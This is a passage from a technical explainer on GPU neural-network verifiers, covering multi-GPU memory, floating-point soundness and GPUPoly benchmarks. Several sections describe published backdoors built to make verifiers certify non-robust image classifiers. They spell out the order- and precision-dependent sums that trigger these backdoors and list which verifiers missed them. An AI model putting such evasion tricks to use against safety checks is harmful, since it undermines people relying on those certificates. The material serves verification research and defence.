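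Back-substitution works in the same way. In the toy network, one GPU could hold x3 and x5, and the other x4 and x6. To bound x7 = x5 + x6 from above, they compute:

- First GPU: 0.5·x3 + 1 = 0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 1
- Second GPU: 0.5·x4 + 1 = 0.5·x1 − 0.5·x2 + 1

The sum is x1 + 2, which again gives an upper bound of 3. The x2 terms cancel only when the GPUs exchange their results, so the GPUs have to add the coefficients before inserting the input ranges. Each part alone can reach 2, so inserting the ranges first and then adding the two maximums would give a bound of 4.

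Vorobyov and Ilyushin estimate the memory for a network with d layers of width h. If the analysis keeps C coefficient matrices in memory at once, a single GPU has to store about

(d + C)·h²

numbers. With P GPUs, tensor parallelism reduces this to (d + C)·h²/P on each.

The measured saving is close to this estimate. On a network with the large layer from the example and a single output, peak memory for a batch of 2,048 inputs fell from 26.8 GB to 13.5 GB per GPU. However, this test is favourable because the network has only one hidden layer, so no back-substitution from a hidden layer has to cross an earlier ReLU.

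The method works less well on deeper networks. The analysis needs concrete bounds for the ReLU inputs inside each pair of layers, and computing them by back-substitution would require the GPUs to communicate at every step. Vorobyov and Ilyushin use interval bounds there instead. The table shows how far the resulting output bounds differ from those computed on a single GPU, for three MNIST networks from the 2022 verification competition at ε = 0.02.

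| Network | Pairs of layers | Largest change in a lower bound | Largest change in an upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256×2 | 1 | 0.00000006 | 0.00000006 |
| 256×4 | 2 | 5.64 | 3.98 |
| 256×6 | 3 | 792 | 750 |

Every change loosened the bounds, so they remained valid. Vorobyov and Ilyushin attribute the agreement on the smallest network to its only pair having no ReLU inside. A ReLU there would also do no harm if the pair starts at the input, because interval bounds are still exact at the input but already loose in later pairs.

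The table doesn't include the widths of the single-GPU bounds, so we can't tell by what factor they loosened. But a lower bound that is 792 too low will hardly ever prove robustness. Vorobyov and Ilyushin suggest that back-substitution across the pairs, with carefully timed exchanges, could recover most of the precision. They did not build this version because their second technique already gives exact agreement.

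### Splitting only the stored weights

The second technique, fully sharded data parallelism, splits only the storage of the weights. Each GPU permanently holds a share of every weight matrix. Just before the analysis reaches a layer, the GPUs exchange their shares of its matrix so that each has a complete copy. When the step is finished, each GPU immediately deletes the shares it received.

Every GPU therefore performs the same calculation as a single GPU would, in the same order. In eight tests on networks with layers of 256 neurons, the bounds agreed to the last bit. The technique took about 100 lines of Python, compared with about 500 for tensor parallelism.

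The saving is smaller because each GPU still holds all the coefficient matrices. Vorobyov and Ilyushin estimate the peak at

(d/P + 1 + C)·h²

numbers per GPU, where the 1 stands for the weight matrix currently in use. The next table applies both formulas to a network with four layers of 16,384 neurons. It assumes C = 4, for the upper and lower coefficients before and after one step.

| GPUs | Tensor parallelism, per GPU | Sharded storage, per GPU |
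|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.6 GB | 8.6 GB |
| 2 | 4.3 GB | 7.5 GB |
| 4 | 2.1 GB | 6.4 GB |
| 8 | 1.1 GB | 5.9 GB |

With sharded storage, each GPU needs at least 5.4 GB for the coefficients and one weight matrix, however many GPUs there are. Adding chunking would reduce the memory for the coefficients, which sharding alone does not. If each chunk held a tenth of the rows, the coefficients would take up 0.4 GB instead of 4.3 GB, and eight GPUs would need about 2 GB each. However, the GPUs would have to gather the weights again for every chunk, and Vorobyov and Ilyushin did not test the combination.

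Their measurements on two GPUs show larger savings than the formula predicts.

| Network | Peak, one GPU | Peak per GPU, two GPUs | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 layers of 4,096 | 3.8 GB | 2.5 GB | 34% |
| 4 layers of 8,192 | 14.8 GB | 9.8 GB | 34% |
| 8 layers of 4,096 | 16.7 GB | 10.2 GB | 39% |

For four layers and values of C between 1 and 4, the formula gives savings of 12.5% to 20%. The weights can't account for the difference. Four layers of 4,096 neurons have about 0.27 GB of weights, so storing half of them elsewhere saves 0.13 GB, but the peak fell by almost 1.3 GB. Vorobyov and Ilyushin attribute the rest to additional buffers that auto_LiRPA allocates on a single GPU and that their version partly avoids. If so, a single-GPU program without those buffers might achieve much of the saving.

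On networks with layers of 1,024 neurons or fewer, gathering the weights took more memory than sharding saved. The study reports no running times. Sharded storage cannot speed up the analysis, because every GPU runs the whole analysis and gathering the weights takes extra time. All the tests used two GPUs, and the fully connected networks in the memory tests had hidden layers of equal width, so the results for larger machines and other shapes are predictions.

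Vorobyov and Ilyushin rejected a third technique, pipeline parallelism, which places successive groups of layers on different GPUs. They argue that a backward pass crosses all the layers and would have to move full weight matrices between GPUs. However, each GPU could keep its weights and pass the coefficient matrix to the GPU that holds the preceding layers. Several GPUs could then work at once on different chunks of the matrix's rows, but nobody appears to have measured this for back-substitution.

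### When the ReLU slopes fill the memory

A complete verifier such as α-β-CROWN has a different memory problem, because it processes hundreds or thousands of subproblems together to keep the GPU busy. These subproblems come from branch and bound, which the verifier uses if its first bounds are too loose. It picks an unstable neuron and splits the problem into one case where the neuron's ReLU input is negative and one where it isn't. It then computes new bounds for both cases and splits again where necessary.

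A verifier that optimises the slopes of the lower ReLU lines, as α-CROWN does, uses a separate set of slopes for each subproblem and can use a separate set for each output property within a subproblem. It must keep these slopes from one round of optimisation to the next, but it can discard the coefficient matrices after every pass.

Vorobyov and Ilyushin found that these slopes take up far more memory than the weights. For the 256×6 network, they report about 1.5 GB of slopes and 1.5 MB of weights. Splitting the weights is pointless in this case, and gathering them slightly raised peak memory use.

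| Network | Subproblems per batch | Peak, one GPU | Peak per GPU, two GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256×6 | 512 | 212 MB | 216 MB |
| 256×6 | 4,096 | 1,537 MB | 1,541 MB |
| ResNet-medium | 64 | 960 MB | 930 MB |
| ResNet-large | 64 | 4,611 MB | 4,642 MB |

The two residual networks classify images from CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 classes. ResNet-large has about 95 MB of weights and more than 4 GB of slopes. The verifier proved this network's property with optimised slopes alone, before any branching, so slopes can take up most of the memory even without many subproblems.

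The figure of 1.5 GB probably includes more than the slopes. It almost equals the peak memory use for the larger batch, which must also include coefficients and other temporary data. Between the two batch sizes, the peak rises by about 0.37 MB per subproblem, or around 60 numbers for each of the network's roughly 1,500 hidden neurons. Separate slopes for each output property account for some of this increase, and their gradients and the optimiser's stored state likely account for more. The study doesn't break down the total, but the weights make up only about a thousandth of it.

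An early version of this experiment seemed to show that sharded storage reduced memory by a factor of 27. Vorobyov and Ilyushin traced this to a difference in workload. The one-GPU version of the verifier automatically enlarged its batches and removed solved subproblems, but the two-GPU version had both features switched off. When they added a setting that made both versions process the same subproblems, the advantage disappeared.

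The simplest way to save memory is to use smaller batches. Reducing the batch size from 4,096 subproblems to 512 cuts peak memory by a factor of seven, but ten rounds then cover only 6,236 subproblems instead of 49,888. Vorobyov and Ilyushin propose splitting the slopes across GPUs as the next step but have not yet tried it.

auto_LiRPA has an option that reduces the number of slopes. When it optimises the bounds of hidden neurons, each of these neurons can have its own slope for every unstable ReLU in the earlier layers. For a layer of 1,000 neurons behind five ReLU layers of 1,000, that makes up to five million slopes for a single input region. With the option switched on, all neurons in the layer share one set of at most 5,000. The bounds stay valid but become slightly looser, since the best slope for one neuron's bound may be a poor choice for another's.

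## Do the guarantees hold under floating-point arithmetic?

The proofs so far treat coefficients and bounds as exact real numbers. Computers use floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of digits, so most operations introduce a small rounding error. GPUPoly accounts for these errors, while most other GPU verifiers don't. But its guarantee applies only to networks that run in the same precision as the analysis, and it can fail if the network adds its terms in a different order.

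### Why the order of a sum matters

Single precision (float32), the default in the main machine-learning libraries, stores 24 significant binary digits. It can represent every whole number up to 2^24, or 16,777,216, but just above that only the even ones. Adding 1 to 16,777,216 therefore gives 16,777,216 again. The same three numbers can have two different sums:

- (16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 = 0
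- (16,777,216 − 16,777,216) + 1 = 1

Floating-point addition is not associative, so the result can depend on the order of the operations. In single precision (float32), which stores 24 binary digits, (2^24 + 1) − 2^24 gives 0, while (2^24 − 2^24) + 1 gives 1. Double precision (float64) stores 53 binary digits and gives 1 in both cases, but the same discrepancy appears when 2^24 is replaced by 2^53.

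This matters especially on GPUs, which split long sums among many threads and then combine the partial results. The order of the additions can change with the hardware, the software library and the number of images in a batch. *TAO* (2025), a paper on checking the results of neural network computations, adds that GPU software may merge several operations into one or schedule them differently from run to run. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) compared five implementations of convolution available in PyTorch and found that the implementations' rounding errors usually differed after one layer.

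### The verifier's errors and the network's errors

A verifier has to deal with rounding in two places. Rounding in its own calculations can turn a lower bound of −0.000001 into +0.000001, which would appear to prove robustness. The network also rounds when it runs, so its outputs differ from those of the ideal network that the verifier analyzes. Calculating with exact fractions in the verifier would avoid the first problem but not the second.

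Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, call a verifier theoretically sound if its bounds contain the exact output, and practically sound if they contain every output the deployed network can produce. They show the difference with the sum 1 + 1 + 16,777,216. A verifier that adds from left to right gets exactly 16,777,218, so its interval has width zero even with careful rounding. A network that adds the same numbers starting with the largest gets 16,777,216, which is outside that interval.

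### Interval coefficients and outward rounding

GPUPoly represents each coefficient as an interval to account for rounding errors in its own calculations. In each operation, it rounds the lower end down and the upper end up, so the interval always contains the exact coefficient. According to Müller and colleagues, the bounds then describe a set of polyhedra instead of a single one.

To allow for rounding in the network, GPUPoly also widens every term of a sum before adding it, moving each end of the term outward to the next representable number. This follows a method that Miné developed in 2004 for finding run-time errors in floating-point programs.

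*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) describes how GPUPoly's code performs a single multiply-add. The example below, which uses decimal numbers with three significant digits, multiplies a coefficient in [1.23, 1.24] by a weight of 2.34 and adds the product to a running sum in [12.3, 12.4].

| Step | Lower end | Upper end |
|---|---|---|
| Exact product | 2.8782 | 2.9016 |
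| Rounded to the nearest number | 2.88 | 2.90 |
| Moved outward by one unit in the last digit | 2.87 | 2.91 |
| Added to the running sum | 15.17 | 15.31 |
| Rounded outward | 15.1 | 15.4 |

With exact arithmetic, the result would lie between 15.1782 and 15.3016, inside the computed interval. Rounding to the nearest number made the product's interval too narrow at both ends, and moving the ends outward corrected this. A negative weight would reverse the order of the two products, so the code computes both and takes the smaller as the lower end.

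An ordinary multiply-add takes one multiplication and one addition, while the interval version takes two multiplications, a minimum, a maximum, two outward adjustments of the bounds and two additions. If both factors are intervals, it takes four multiplications instead of two. Müller and colleagues report that ensuring floating-point soundness doubles memory use and more than doubles the number of floating-point operations.

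The standard libraries for matrix products (BLAS) can't round the two ends of an interval in different directions, so Müller and colleagues wrote their own matrix product around the interval multiply-add. They used CUTLASS, a library of GPU code templates, to divide the matrices into blocks.

### Evidence of false certificates

Jia and Rinard showed that rounding errors can invalidate proofs about ordinary trained networks. They tested MIPVerify, a complete verifier that relies on an optimisation solver, on networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10. They adjusted the brightness of images until MIPVerify could only just prove them robust, then found misclassified images within the certified regions for all five PyTorch implementations. They also constructed a network for which rounding errors in CROWN led to a wrong result.

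In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (2021), Zombori and colleagues built a network with a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that changes its predictions. The backdoor exploits numerical errors in the verifier's solver, so the verifier certifies the network as robust when it isn't. When Szász and colleagues later ran this network through other tools, MIPVerify and two more verifiers that use optimisation missed the backdoor, but DeepPoly and the CROWN-based tools they could test didn't.

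### Backdoors that depend on the computer

Szász and colleagues then built backdoors whose effect depends on the computer running the network. Each contains a neuron that computes a sum like the ones above, so its output varies with the precision or the order of addition. That output determines whether the network's predictions stay the same or nearly all become wrong.

They added five such backdoors to a small convolutional network for MNIST. Two respond to precision and three to the order of addition. They then ran the networks in PyTorch and Flux, a Julia library, on CPUs and GPUs, with batches of one and ten images.

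The backdoors can drastically reduce accuracy. In PyTorch on a GPU, one of the networks classified 98.11% of the test images correctly when it processed them in batches of ten, but only 0.11% when it processed them one at a time. Only the hardest order backdoor, which very few orders activate, stayed inactive in all eight environments.

Each verifier analyzed 100 test images and passed if it certified none of them as robust, since the backdoor can change the prediction for any image.

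| Verifiers | Precision | Order, easy | Order, harder | Order, hardest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIPVerify, MN-BaB, β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN | Missed | Found | Missed | Missed |
| DeepPoly, RefinePoly, DeepZ, RefineZono | Missed | Found | Found | Missed |

The verifiers in the second row come from the same research group as GPUPoly. Szász and colleagues suggest that these verifiers found the harder backdoor because they use wider intervals, or because they happened to add in a different order. Either way, their success was partly luck, since every verifier missed the hardest order backdoor.

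### Would GPUPoly find them?

Szász and colleagues did not test GPUPoly, but GPUPoly's rule for multiply-adds is simple enough to apply to their sums by hand. The precision backdoor that activates in single precision uses 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216, which is 0 in single precision and 1 in double. Running in single precision, GPUPoly bounds this sum by −3 and 5, a range that includes both values. Running in double precision, it gives bounds that are extremely close to 1 and exclude 0.

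GPUPoly certifies only networks that run in the same precision as the analysis. Murray found that ERAN, the toolkit that includes GPUPoly, always runs it in double precision. Most networks run in single precision, so a proof from ERAN's default setup doesn't cover the rounding errors of a typical deployed network.

The hardest order backdoor adds 512 ones, then adds 16,777,216 and subtracts it, which gives 512. If 16,777,216 is added before the ones, each addition of 1 has no effect and the result is 0. GPUPoly's rule, applied in the order written, gives a lower bound of about 508, so it would miss the backdoor.

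Szász and colleagues prove that Miné's widening can't cover every order of summation. It widens each term in proportion to that term's size, but the rounding errors depend on the size of the running sum, which can be much larger in a different order. Their proof contradicts the claim by Müller and colleagues that GPUPoly captures the results of all execution orders.

One remedy is to fix the order of addition. A verifier that uses the same order, precision and rounding rules as the network is then practically sound. But software that guarantees a fixed order runs more slowly and takes more work to build, according to *TAO*. If the order isn't fixed, a verifier could search for the one that gives the most extreme result, but Szász and colleagues suspect that this problem is NP-hard. Jia and Rinard suggest using quantized networks, which calculate with integers. Integer sums are the same in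 any order as long as they don't overflow.

The verifier also has to model how the network will run. Most verifiers read networks in a standard file format called ONNX. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) points out that ONNX's documentation describes convolution in a single sentence, with no mathematical definition. Some researchers therefore translate networks into C code and verify that code, as *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) describes, but so far this works only for small networks.

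### Bounds that hold for any order

A classical result from numerical analysis bounds the rounding error of a weighted sum regardless of the order of addition. For n products w·x, the error is at most

((1 + u)^n − 1) · (|w₁x₁| + … + |wₙxₙ|)

plus a tiny amount for numbers close to zero. Here u is the largest relative error of one operation, which is 2^−24 in single precision. When n·u is small, the first factor is about n·u.

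For the hardest backdoor, n is 514 and the absolute values add up to about 33.6 million, so the error is at most about 1,028. The exact sum is 512, so the computed result must lie between −516 and 1,540. This interval includes 0, so a verifier that used the formula would cover the backdoor's effect, but the interval is very wide because the formula allows for the worst order of summation.

Murray uses this result in a different kind of certifier, one based on a Lipschitz constant, which is an upper bound on how fast the difference between two class scores can change as the input changes. If the correct class leads by more than this constant times the radius of the input region, no input in the region can change the prediction. Murray's method also subtracts a bound on the network's rounding errors from the lead and checks that no number becomes too large for the floating-point format.

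Murray compared this certifier with GPUPoly on five fully connected image classifiers. The table shows, for each method, the percentage of test images that were classified correctly and certified as robust. GPUPoly's task was easier because it had to prove robustness on smaller regions.

| Dataset | GPUPoly, double precision | Double precision, plus single-precision product errors | GPUPoly, single precision | Murray's certifier, single precision |
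|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.09 | 96.73 | 90.46 | 95.31 |
| Fashion MNIST | 49.43 | 17.49 | 0.02 | 79.08 |
| CIFAR-10 | 41.26 | 3.00 | 0.02 | 27.52 |
| EMNIST-ByClass | 74.46 | 52.13 | 0.00 | 75.01 |
| EMNIST-Balanced | 54.54 | 0.69 | 0.00 | 70.06 |

In double precision, GPUPoly didn't lose any proofs by accounting for rounding. Its results stayed the same when Murray removed the widening for rounding error from the products. In single precision, where each rounding error can be about 500 million times as large, GPUPoly proved almost nothing on four of the five networks.

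The third column helps to explain why. Here, Murray kept GPUPoly's calculations in double precision but widened each product by the error it could have in a single-precision network. This version isn't sound, because it doesn't fully allow for errors in the additions, but it shows that the network's errors alone can make most of the proofs fail. Errors in GPUPoly's own single-precision calculations cause further failures. On EMNIST-ByClass, a dataset of handwritten letters and digits, the share falls from 74% to 52% with the network's product errors and to zero in a full single-precision analysis.

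Murray attributes the difference between the two methods to how they account for rounding errors. GPUPoly widens every product during back-substitution, and these margins compound as a pass goes through more layers. Murray's certifier computes one error term for the final scores. That term also grows with depth, but it stayed small compared with the scores on four of the networks. On CIFAR-10, the certifier lost about a quarter of the proofs it could make with exact arithmetic.

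Half precision (float16), which stores only 11 significant binary digits, was too coarse for both methods. Neither certified a single image.

### Which GPU verifiers account for rounding?

GPUPoly is the main GPU verifier that explicitly protects against rounding errors. Murray knows of no public tool besides ERAN that accounts for a network's floating-point errors and has been shown to work on networks the size of those in the comparison. Müller and colleagues describe the GPU version of CROWN-IBP as unsound under floating-point arithmetic.

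Szász and colleagues count α-β-CROWN and related tools as theoretically sound, but Murray lists α-β-CROWN among the verifiers that assume exact arithmetic both in the network and in their own calculations. Jia and Rinard obtained a false result from CROWN, which supports Murray's view, at least for the version they tested.

Singh and colleagues prove that Scepter's prepared code returns the same bounds as the general program, but they prove this only for exact arithmetic. Scepter passes its code to a compiler that can merge operations, which may change the rounding. The proof doesn't establish how far rounding can move the computed bounds.

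When Vorobyov and Ilyushin split the storage of the weights between two GPUs, the bounds matched those from one GPU to the last bit. This shows that both setups made the same rounding errors, not that the bounds are sound. If a bound is slightly too high on one GPU, it is too high by the same amount on two.

### Is a small numerical risk acceptable?

For networks that nobody has tampered with, the risk appears small. Murray used three normally trained networks to examine an earlier certifier that assumes the network runs in exact arithmetic. Pairs of images refuted its certificates, but only at radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. At the usual radii of 0.141 to 0.3, a search around every certified test image found no counterexample.

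Most certificates have some slack, because the correct class leads by more than the proof requires and the method overestimates how much the scores can change. Rounding errors in these networks are smaller than that slack. DeepPoly also overestimates, so its proofs probably have similar protection, except when the final lower bound is barely above zero. A researcher comparing training methods may mind a rare false certificate less than doubling the memory or losing most proofs in single precision.

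The argument fails if someone else supplies the network. Murray altered the MNIST network by adding large constants that cancel in exact arithmetic but greatly increase the rounding errors. Its accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the earlier certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images. For 24 of these, Murray found an image inside the certified region that the network classified differently. Similar changes to the Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks produced 204 and 370 false certificates. The true counts may be higher, because the search can miss counterexamples.

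The changes increased the rounding errors about a millionfold but left the slack in the certificates almost the same, so a larger safety margin wouldn't have revealed the problem. A verifier that assumes exact arithmetic can't distinguish the altered network from the original, so it offers little protection when the network comes from an untrusted source.

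## How fast and how precise did GPUPoly prove in its experiments?

GPUPoly proved as many images robust as the CPU version of DeepPoly, and on some networks it was thousands of times faster, even though it did extra work to account for rounding errors. Its speed depended heavily on how the networks were trained. The median time per image was 16.9 milliseconds for a ResNet18 trained for provability and 397 seconds for one trained to resist attacks.

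### Networks, images and radii

In their 2021 evaluation, Müller and colleagues tested GPUPoly on 16 classifiers for MNIST and CIFAR-10, ranging from a fully connected network with 3,010 neurons to ResNet34, with 967,000. They ran GPUPoly on an Nvidia Tesla V100 with 16 GB of memory.

The networks differ in size and training method. Standard training uses only the original images. PGD (projected gradient descent) training searches for a damaging perturbation of each image and trains on the perturbed image. DiffAI training computes bounds over the whole region around each image and adjusts the weights to improve those bounds.

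For the comparison with DeepPoly, Müller and colleagues took the first 500 test images for each network and kept the ones it classified correctly. They chose values of ε that were common in tests of verifiers and made the proofs hard enough to be informative. They used larger values for DiffAI networks because these can be proved robust at larger ε. On CIFAR-10, ε was 8/255 for DiffAI networks and 1/500 for the others, so the numbers of proofs don't show which network is more robust.

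### The speedup over DeepPoly

Müller and colleagues tested an earlier version of GPUPoly in 2020. That version back-substituted every neuron, so its results show what the GPU and the data layout achieve without early termination. The times are means per image.

| Network | Training | ε | Correct, out of 500 | Proved by both | DeepPoly on a CPU | GPUPoly, 2020 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
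| 6×500, MNIST | Standard | 8/255 | 493 | 334 | 8.3 s | 0.08 s | 104 |
| ConvBig, MNIST | DiffAI | 3/10 | 487 | 441 | 12 s | 0.35 s | 34 |
| ConvSuper, MNIST | Standard | 8/255 | 495 | 428 | 271 s | 1.6 s | 169 |
| 6×500, CIFAR-10 | Standard | 1/500 | 282 | 219 | 15 s | 0.11 s | 136 |
| ConvBig, CIFAR-10 | DiffAI | 8/255 | 226 | 127 | 38 s | 0.5 s | 76 |
| ConvLarge, CIFAR-10 | DiffAI | 8/255 | 232 | 138 | 309 s | 2.5 s | 124 |

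DeepPoly ran on a 14-core processor, which was faster than the 10-core processor in the GPU machine.

The 2021 results show much larger speedups. On the 6×500 network for MNIST, the median runtime was 8.3 seconds for DeepPoly and 9.06 milliseconds for GPUPoly, making GPUPoly about 916 times faster. On ConvLarge, the medians were 309 seconds and 4.54 milliseconds, a speedup of about 68,000 times. GPUPoly took half as long on ConvLarge as on the 6×500 network, although ConvLarge has 76 times as many neurons.

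Early termination probably accounts for most of GPUPoly's speedup since 2020. Its runtime fell by a factor of about 9 on the 6×500 network, which has standard training, and by a factor of about 550 on ConvLarge, where DiffAI training leaves far fewer neurons to back-substitute. Both factors are rough because they compare an earlier mean with a later median.

The ratio of 916 also conflicts with the text of the 2021 paper, which gives the speedup on normally trained networks as "up to 250x". The ratio may compare a mean with a median. The CPU times of 8.3 and 309 seconds are identical to the 2020 figures, which Müller and colleagues described as means, and they may have kept these numbers when they switched to medians for GPUPoly. DeepPoly's mean and median should be close, because full back-substitution takes a similar amount of work for every image, but GPUPoly's times vary much more. If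 GPUPoly averaged 33 milliseconds on the 6×500 network, the ratio of the means would be 250, and a few slow images could raise the mean that far above the median of 9.06 milliseconds. But the figure of 250 could equally be left over from an earlier round of experiments.

### Against CROWN-IBP

CROWN-IBP back-substitutes only from the outputs, so it does far less work than GPUPoly. On the normally trained networks, GPUPoly proved 20,695 robustness properties and CROWN-IBP proved none. This comparison must have used many more than 500 images per network, because 500 images on each of even all 16 networks would give only 8,000 properties.

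On networks trained for provability, GPUPoly still proved more properties than CROWN-IBP, but by a much smaller margin, because interval bounds are already fairly tight on these networks. CROWN-IBP was faster in most cases.

In 2020, Müller and colleagues found the same pattern with another competing method, HBox. HBox also runs on GPUs, but it uses zonotopes, a simpler representation of the relations between neurons.

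| Networks | Properties tested | Proved by HBox | Proved by GPUPoly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 with standard training | 1,270 | 1 | 981 |
| 2 residual, PGD | 810 | 0 | 646 |
| 3 convolutional, DiffAI | 945 | 691 | 706 |
| 4 residual, DiffAI | 719 | 480 | 520 |

A method that needs less computation, such as HBox, may therefore be enough for a network already trained for provability. On the convolutional DiffAI networks, HBox would have missed only 15 of GPUPoly's 706 proofs, and it took at most 0.27 seconds per image.

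The CROWN-IBP times for residual networks are weak evidence of GPUPoly's relative speed, because Müller and colleagues had to write their own, slower version of CROWN-IBP for these networks. The slower version shouldn't affect the number of proofs if it computes the same bounds. But CROWN-IBP also saved time by not accounting for rounding errors.

Comparisons with CROWN-IBP and HBox don't show how GPUPoly performs against another GPU program that runs the full DeepPoly analysis. In 2020, Müller and colleagues tried a PyTorch implementation, but it ran out of memory on their smallest convolutional network, which has 48,000 neurons. Later tools made such a comparison possible. Singh and colleagues found that one of them, Scepter, was 6.57 times as fast as GPUPoly on average.

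### Why training changes the running time

The two ResNet18 networks have the same architecture, but GPUPoly's median time was 397 seconds for the one trained with PGD (ε = 1/500) and 16.9 milliseconds for the one trained with DiffAI (ε = 8/255). The analysis of the DiffAI network was about 23,000 times faster even though its input region was almost 16 times as wide in every pixel, which would normally mean more work.

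The reason is early termination. DiffAI training keeps the computed bounds tight, so the interval passes leave few neurons to back-substitute. PGD training tests individual perturbed images and does not directly tighten the bounds, so interval analysis may fail to show that a stable neuron is stable. GPUPoly then has to start back-substituting the neuron to establish this.

According to Müller and colleagues, GPUPoly has the same running time as DeepPoly on PGD-trained networks. By DeepPoly they probably mean GPUPoly's own back-substitution when it skips nothing. They can hardly mean the CPU version, which failed to finish a single image on the PGD-trained ResNet18 within two hours, so GPUPoly was at least 18 times as fast. Zhong and colleagues' run took 29 hours for one image on a ResNet18 of the same size at the same ε, which would make GPUPoly about 260 times as fast, though the hardware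 was different.

Later measurements support this explanation. In *CTBENCH*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) compared networks from several training methods. They applied 50 random perturbations to each image and counted the neurons whose inputs switched between negative and positive, which gives a lower bound on the number of unstable neurons. Training against attacks reduced this count compared with standard training, and training for provability reduced it further. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, a network trained on interval bounds had about a third as many unstable neurons as one trained against attacks.

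A factor of three is far too small to explain a factor of 23,000. They also found that, in networks trained for provability, the share of neurons that visibly switched was very close to the upper limit from interval analysis. Interval analysis therefore identifies nearly every stable neuron in these networks, which is what GPUPoly's first pass has to do.

Researchers were training networks to make verification faster before GPUPoly. In *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018) first trained networks to have many zero weights, then added a training goal that favours stable neurons. Adding this goal made verification another 4 to 13 times faster.

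### The 2020 shortcut on residual networks

How far the 2020 version of GPUPoly back-substituted also depended on how the network was trained. On residual networks trained with DiffAI, Müller and colleagues stopped each pass at the first residual block it reached, because going further added little precision. On the PGD-trained networks, stopping early lost a significant amount of precision, so every pass continued to the input.

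| Network | Training | ε | Correct, out of 500 | Proved | Mean time, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNetTiny | PGD | 1/500 | 391 | 322 | 20 s |
| ResNet18 | PGD | 1/500 | 419 | 324 | 1,021 s |
| ResNetTiny | DiffAI | 8/255 | 184 | 127 | 5.0 s |
| SkipNet18 | DiffAI | 8/255 | 168 | 140 | 41 s |
| ResNet18 | DiffAI | 8/255 | 193 | 139 | 26 s |
| ResNet34 | DiffAI | 8/255 | 174 | 114 | 59 s |

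Even with this shortcut, the DiffAI version of ResNet18 was only 39 times as fast as the PGD version. The 23,000-fold gap appeared in the 2021 results.

The shortcut may not work on other networks trained for provability. When Singh and colleagues varied the number of back-substitution steps on their 32 Neuton networks, precision stopped improving anywhere from zero steps to the full depth, depending on the network. They saw broad trends but could not predict this point from the training method. On networks where precision levelled off early, stopping there made the analysis up to 139 times faster without losing precision, so it can be worth testing a few step limits on a sample of images first.

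### The accuracy of the easy networks

The networks that GPUPoly analyzed fastest were often poor classifiers. In the 2020 tests, the DiffAI-trained ResNet18 classified 193 of 500 CIFAR-10 images correctly (39%), compared with 419 (84%) for the PGD-trained version. ResNet34, the largest network in the evaluation, classified 174 correctly (35%). Random guessing would get 10%.

Counting proofs only among correctly classified images leaves out part of this loss. GPUPoly proved 114 of ResNet34's 174 candidates robust, which is 66% of the candidates but 23% of all 500 images.

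Training methods have improved since then, but much of the loss remains. Mao and colleagues trained a seven-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10 with carefully tuned versions of the main methods and used a complete verifier for the proofs. The table gives percentages of all test images at ε = 8/255. MTL-IBP combines training on attacks with training on interval bounds.

| Training | Classified correctly | Correct and proved robust |
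|---|---|---|
| Standard | 91.27 | Not reported |
| PGD | 78.71 | About 0 |
| Interval bounds | 48.51 | 35.28 |
| CROWN-IBP | 48.25 | 32.59 |
| MTL-IBP | 54.28 | 35.41 |

The entry for PGD is based on only ten images, and the verifier could not prove any of them robust within 1,000 seconds. The network may be more robust than this suggests, since attacks failed to change its prediction for 35.93% of the test images. Without a proof, though, a stronger attack might still change some of those predictions.

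The loss of accuracy is much smaller for easier tasks. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, MTL-IBP classified 99.18% of images correctly, compared with 99.50% for standard training, and the verifier proved 98.37% robust. Fast proofs for a useful network are therefore realistic on MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 they still require a network that misclassifies almost half the images.

### What the medians hide

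GPUPoly's running times have a long tail because some images leave many more neurons unstable than others. The median does not depend on how slow the slowest images are. If 90 out of 100 images take 17 milliseconds each and the other ten take a minute each, the median is 17 milliseconds, but the mean is about 6 seconds. Checking all 100 images would take about ten minutes, not the 1.7 seconds one would estimate from the median.

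The median runtime describes a typical image, while the mean determines how long a whole test set takes. In later tests on five fully connected networks, Murray reported mean runtimes for GPUPoly of 104 to 631 milliseconds per image in its default double precision. These are well above the 9.06-millisecond median on the 6×500 network, but the networks and graphics card also differed, so the gap can't be due only to comparing means with a median.

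### 22 seconds or 34.5 milliseconds?

The published abstracts by Müller and colleagues give different times for the 34-layer network. The time is about 22 seconds in the conference programme, on the page for their talk, dated 4 April 2021, and in the University of Illinois record of the paper. It is around 34.5 milliseconds on their laboratory's website, where the abstract is otherwise identical, and 34.5 milliseconds in the online preprint. The two figures differ by a factor of about 640.

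The simplest explanation for the discrepancy is that one figure is a mean and the other a median, in which case both could come from the same experiment. For example, if 90% of the images took around 34.5 milliseconds and the rest averaged 220 seconds, the mean would be about 22 seconds. A unit error wouldn't explain the discrepancy, because the digits differ too.

The figures could also come from different versions of GPUPoly. On the PGD-trained ResNet18, the 2020 version took 1,021 seconds, and the time later fell to 397 seconds, by a factor of 2.6. Early termination saves little on that network, so most of this gain probably came from faster code. The 2020 version took 59 seconds on average for ResNet34, and the same gain would reduce that to about 23 seconds. The figure of 22 seconds would therefore fit a version with faster code but no early termination, and adding early termination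 could have reduced it to 34.5 milliseconds.

The match between the two factors is suggestive, but it compares a mean with a median and could be a coincidence. The abstracts don't name the statistic or explain the change, so they don't establish the cause. Until someone reruns the experiment and publishes the full distribution of times, 34.5 milliseconds is best read as the time for a typical image on a network trained for provability. It doesn't indicate the time for a 34-layer network with standard or PGD training.

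## Why do GPUs stand idle during the analysis, and what does preparing it in advance gain?

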